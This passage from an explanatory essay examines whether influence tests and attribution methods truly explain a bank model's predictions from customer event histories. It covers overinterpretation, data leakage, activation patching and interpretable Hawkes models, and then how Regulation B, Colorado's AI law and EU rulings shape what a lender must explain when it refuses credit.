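Four people classified 100 of the photographs from the selected pixels with an average accuracy of 19.2%, compared with about 94% for people who see the full photographs. The networks classified the selected pixels with slightly higher confidence than the complete images.

Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for this, meaning that the network treats parts of an image as strong evidence for a class even though they contain nothing a person would recognise as relevant. They also found it in the larger ImageNet collection. For a photograph of a pizza, the sufficient pixels lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

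The selected pixels were also specific to one trained network. One network classified its own 5% pixel selections with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on those selections. Both networks classify complete photographs well, so they can reach the same answer from different evidence.

New networks trained on the selected pixels did well, even when a network of a different design had chosen the pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns. Selection leakage may explain part of their success, because the positions of the zeroed pixels reveal which pixels the procedure kept.

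A bank's two-visit test is less exposed to one part of this problem because it has far fewer combinations to search. There are only 435 ways to choose two visits from 30, but more than 10⁸⁰ ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024, so a search over pixels can more easily find a combination that happens to suit one network. Visits are also easier to understand than scattered pixels, which is the best reply to the worry about meaningless inputs. But an understandable event can still influence a model for a reason that makes no sense to a person, such as the exact minute of a login.

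A prediction with a small sufficient set can still be unsound. Carter and colleagues found that misclassified photographs had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones, although the networks were less confident about the misclassified ones. Averaging the outputs of several networks made the sufficient sets larger and improved accuracy. A model that needs more than two events may therefore be more reliable than one that needs fewer.

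### Losses after removal

If AUROC falls after events are removed, and the altered histories are not too unfamiliar to the model, then the model relies on those events for at least some customers. The average does not show which customers. The second and third premises can hold for different customers.

Suppose 1,000 customers apply for a card and the full-history model gives each of them a score of 0.8. Customers who don't apply always score 0.4, whichever events the model receives. For 950 applicants, the top two events are redundant, so the score is 0.8 both with those events alone and without them. For the other 50, the top two events work only in combination with the rest of the history, so the score is 0 both with those events alone and without them.

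The full-history AUROC is 1. Keeping only each customer's top two events gives 0.95, and removing them also gives 0.95. No customer's top two events are both sufficient and necessary, even though the bank can truthfully report that keeping two events gives an AUROC within 5% of the full result and that removing them lowers discrimination.

The solution is to run both tests on the same customer with the frozen model. Suppose that keeping only the selected events reproduces Ana's score and removing them changes it substantially, while keeping or removing the same number of random events does neither. Then the model relies on the selected events for Ana's prediction. The conclusion is stronger if several realistic replacements for the missing events give the same result. These tests are enough for someone who only wants to know which events a prediction depends on.

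### From reliance to reasoning

Removing an event removes all its properties at once. Ana's visit 6 is a click on a travel-card banner on 2 April, and it is the latest event in her history. A model could respond to the product, to a click on any banner, or to how recently she was active. Models that use different properties can give the same results in keep-only and removal tests if those properties nearly always occur together in the data.

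An analyst can separate these explanations by changing one property at a time. If replacing the travel card with a savings account leaves Ana's score unchanged, the model does not distinguish between the two products in that history. If moving the click back by a month lowers the score, the click's timing matters. As in a removal test, the altered event should resemble real ones.

A defender of the original argument could reply that "reasoning" need not refer to anything inside the network. If an analyst can predict how the score responds to every change that matters, the internal steps may make no practical difference. This is reasonable, but supporting it would take far more evidence than one keep-only test and one removal test, and even then the analyst could not be sure about kinds of history they never tried.

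### Reliance and cause

A model can rely on an event that has no effect on what the customer does. *CAUSE* (Zhang, Panum and colleagues, 2020) uses attribution to study Granger causality, which lies between a model's reliance on an event and the event's actual effect. One type of event is Granger causal for another if its past occurrences improve predictions of the other type beyond what all the remaining events provide. Zhang and colleagues describe this as weaker than true causality because it is based on predictability.

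Their method first trains a recurrent network to predict the rate of each type of event. It then uses Integrated Gradients to divide each prediction among the past events. The score for the influence of type k′ on type k is

Y(k, k′) = total contribution of all k′ events to predictions of k / number of k′ events

The baseline keeps the times of the events but sets their types to zero. Ordinary training doesn't include such inputs, so Zhang and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the network's predicted rates for them towards zero. The method also assumes that the network fits the data well and that the attribution method is complete, linear and assigns zero attribution to inputs that don't affect the network's output.

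CAUSE's scores recovered known relations well in artificial data. When events only made other events less likely, the scores separated true links from false ones with an AUROC of 0.921, compared with 0.546 for the best competing method. When pairs of events worked together, CAUSE reached 0.991 and the best competing method 0.891. On records of phrases spreading between websites, CAUSE reached only 0.623, but the "true" links in that dataset were an approximation based on which sites linked to each other. Attribution can therefore be informative about event types across a dataset, even though Bilodeau and colleagues showed that it can fail for questions about a single input.

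Attributions from Integrated Gradients can also conflict with the definition of Granger causality. Suppose a bank records every login twice, as a "login" and as a "session start". Neither type improves the prediction of card applications once the other is known, so neither is Granger causal for them. Integrated Gradients may still attribute part of the prediction to both.

Even with a correct Granger result, the bank would not know what to change. If Ana has booked a trip abroad, the trip may lead her both to compare cards and to apply for one, so sending other customers to the comparison page might not produce more applications.

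### Events recorded too early

An event can also be influential because of how an organisation keeps its records. Suppose Ana's application triggers a credit check on 3 April, but the bank's database dates the check to the start of her visit on 2 April. A model trained on these records would learn that credit checks predict applications extremely well. The check would rank high, reproduce the prediction well on its own and change it when removed, so all three premises could be true of an event that had not yet happened when the bank needed the prediction.

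Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EHR2Trace*, measured the effect of a similar error in hospital records. They predicted death by the day after discharge for 131,007 patients, using what was known a few hours after admission. One version of the data included only information available at the time of the prediction. Another gave every diagnosis from the hospital stay the date of admission, as can happen when a hospital stores diagnoses once per stay. These are the results for predictions made six hours after admission:

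| Training histories | Test histories | AUROC | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdated | Backdated | 0.965 | 0.654 |
| Backdated | Properly filtered | 0.642 | 0.071 |
| Properly filtered | Properly filtered | 0.829 | 0.222 |

The model trained on backdated diagnoses appeared to perform very well on data with the same error. On properly filtered histories, it did much worse than a model trained without the false information, so it had learned to rely on the diagnoses at the expense of other evidence. The experiment used logistic regression on counts of medical codes, not a sequence model, and did not include attribution. But training a sequence model on such records would also reward it for using the backdated events.

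Running more keep-only tests on the flawed histories would not reveal the error. Yang and colleagues store two times for each event, when it happened and when the information became available, and include the event only if

event time ≤ prediction time and availability time ≤ prediction time

In one patient's record, a hospital took a blood sample 40.10 hours after admission, and the result became available at 48.07 hours. A prediction made at 44.08 hours has to exclude the result, even though the hospital had already taken the sample. A bank could similarly check whether its most influential types of event were available at the time of prediction, starting with those that staff or software create after an application.

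### Swapping an event's internal representation

Evidence from inside the network can reveal more about the model's reasoning. Language model researchers often use activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the corresponding part produced by another input. For user histories, an analyst could swap the vector that represents one event between two customers.

Take Ana and another customer, Ben, whose histories are alike except that Ben's sixth visit is a balance check. The analyst would:

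1. Run the frozen model on both histories and save each event's vector at every layer.
2. Run it on Ana's history again, but replace the vector for visit 6 at one layer with Ben's.
3. Let the later layers continue from there and compare the three outputs.

The share of the difference that the swap accounts for is

(Ana's score − score after the swap) / (Ana's score − Ben's score)

If Ana's score is 0.30, Ben's is 0.05 and the score after the swap is 0.10, the share is (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.05) = 80%. Repeating the swap at each layer shows where the information is. If a swap in the first layer has a large effect and one in the eighth has none, then by the eighth layer the network has either copied the information to other positions or finished using it.

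The choice of customers determines what the test can establish. If Ben clicked on a savings banner at the same time and on the same kind of device, the swap isolates the difference between the two products. This comes much closer to testing a hypothesis about what the model computes than removing the whole visit does. The swapped-in vector also comes from a real history, unlike a blank.

The method requires access to the network's internals and many extra runs. Testing each of 120 events at each of ten layers takes 1,200 runs for one pair of customers. A vector from Ben's history may not fit with Ana's other events, so the combined state can still be unlike those the network normally produces. By the later layers, the vector for visit 6 may also contain information from visits 3 and 4. Redundancy remains a problem, because a swap may have no effect if a second event carries the same information.

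### Models that expose each event's contribution

Another approach is to build a model whose predictions are easier to take apart. The model in Boyd, Warrington and colleagues (2025), in *Hyper Hawkes Processes*, predicts when the next event will occur and of what type. Each past event makes a separate contribution that changes over time, and the predicted rate is

λ = σ(μ + x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the current contribution of event i, μ is a background level, and σ is a function that keeps the rate positive. Leaving out one xᵢ shows how that event affects the rate without running the network again.

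The model remained accurate with this structure. Across six measures and seven datasets, its average rank among eight models was 2.6, slightly ahead of the next-best model at 2.7. It also used 54% fewer parameters than the next-best model on average.

The contributions still leave out part of the computation. A separate recurrent network reads the history and controls how all the contributions change, and Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that its internal workings are opaque. In one of their artificial tasks, a green event causes the event before it, either blue or orange, to repeat after a delay. The model learned to predict the correct colour, but the blue and orange events had almost no measured contribution, and the prediction was attributed to the green event. The information about which colour to repeat must have passed through the control network, so an event that determines the prediction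 can look irrelevant.

In the same task, two green events shared the credit for one repeated event, although only one of them had caused it. Boyd and colleagues say that the contributions describe how the model makes its predictions and should not be confused with causes.

*TimeSliver* (2026) takes a related approach to classifying time series. It linearly combines the raw series with a version converted into symbols, and computes positive and negative scores for each time segment. Across seven datasets, its scores were on average 11% better than the best competing methods. In the Capital One benchmark, however, its built-in scores did slightly worse than Integrated Gradients on a convolutional network. The two methods were explaining different models in that comparison.

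The main practical drawback of both designs is that a company has to adopt a new model, because Hyper Hawkes processes and TimeSliver explain their own predictions, not those of a transformer the company already uses. The version of the Hyper Hawkes process that Boyd and colleagues tested also describes each event only by its time and type, so a bank would have to extend it to use amounts or static context.

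### What a lender has to explain

Katariya and colleagues write that banks still rely on tree-based models mainly because of regulatory needs such as explaining loan denials. They say their two-visit result supports the use of their explanations if regulators raise concerns, but whether it does depends on what the law requires a bank to explain.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". They must also be specific. According to the rule's text, as quoted by BankersOnline, it is not enough to say that an applicant failed to reach the required score.

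The two-visit result does not meet this standard, for several reasons:

- It is an average over customers, while the notice has to explain one person's refusal.
- It comes from a new model, so it doesn't identify the factors that the original model scored.
- The influence scores are unsigned, so they can't separate events that counted against an applicant from events in the applicant's favour.
- The static context and the summary of three years of other activity may contain the main reason, which a ranking of visits would miss.

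The best argument for Capital One's approach is that the law requires a lender to give only the principal reasons for a refusal, not to explain how or why each factor counted. According to the official interpretation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A short list of events could therefore be acceptable if the bank tested it on the original model for each refused applicant. The bank would also have to describe what the events contained, since "your visit on 17 March" is not a useful reason.

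These rules probably do not apply to Capital One's current model, which ranks offers and other content for customers. Under Regulation B, as published by the CFPB, a request for information becomes an application if the lender evaluates the person's information, decides not to approve the request and says so. Showing Ana a savings account instead of a credit card probably does not count as refusing her credit, although fair-lending rules can still matter for marketing.

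On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). It was one of 67 documents withdrawn that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which explains how lawyers can still use them in court. The duty to give specific reasons remains because it is in the regulation itself. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the agency has also rolled back its rule on fair lending, another area of law that Katariya and colleagues cite.

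In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for unfair lending practices (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). An influence score could show that a model uses a rent payment, but not whether the payment stands in for a characteristic the bank must not use.

Some state rules go further than Regulation B. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). Banks will also have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes in it. If the model received a customer's whole history, showing only the two top-ranked visits would not be enough. The rules also expressly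 cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An advertisement ranking would seldom have effects that serious.

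The court said more about what an explanation should contain in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that one suitable explanation might be to describe how far different personal data would have changed the result.

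A bank can produce that kind of explanation by changing one person's history and rerunning the original model. Suppose an applicant scores 0.42, the cut-off for a loan is 0.50, and the history contains two returned payments. Replacing either one with a normal payment leaves the score at 0.42, but replacing both raises it to 0.56. Testing one event at a time would suggest that neither mattered, but testing both together shows that the returned payments were a reason for the refusal. The applicant also learns that correcting only one of them would not have changed the decision.
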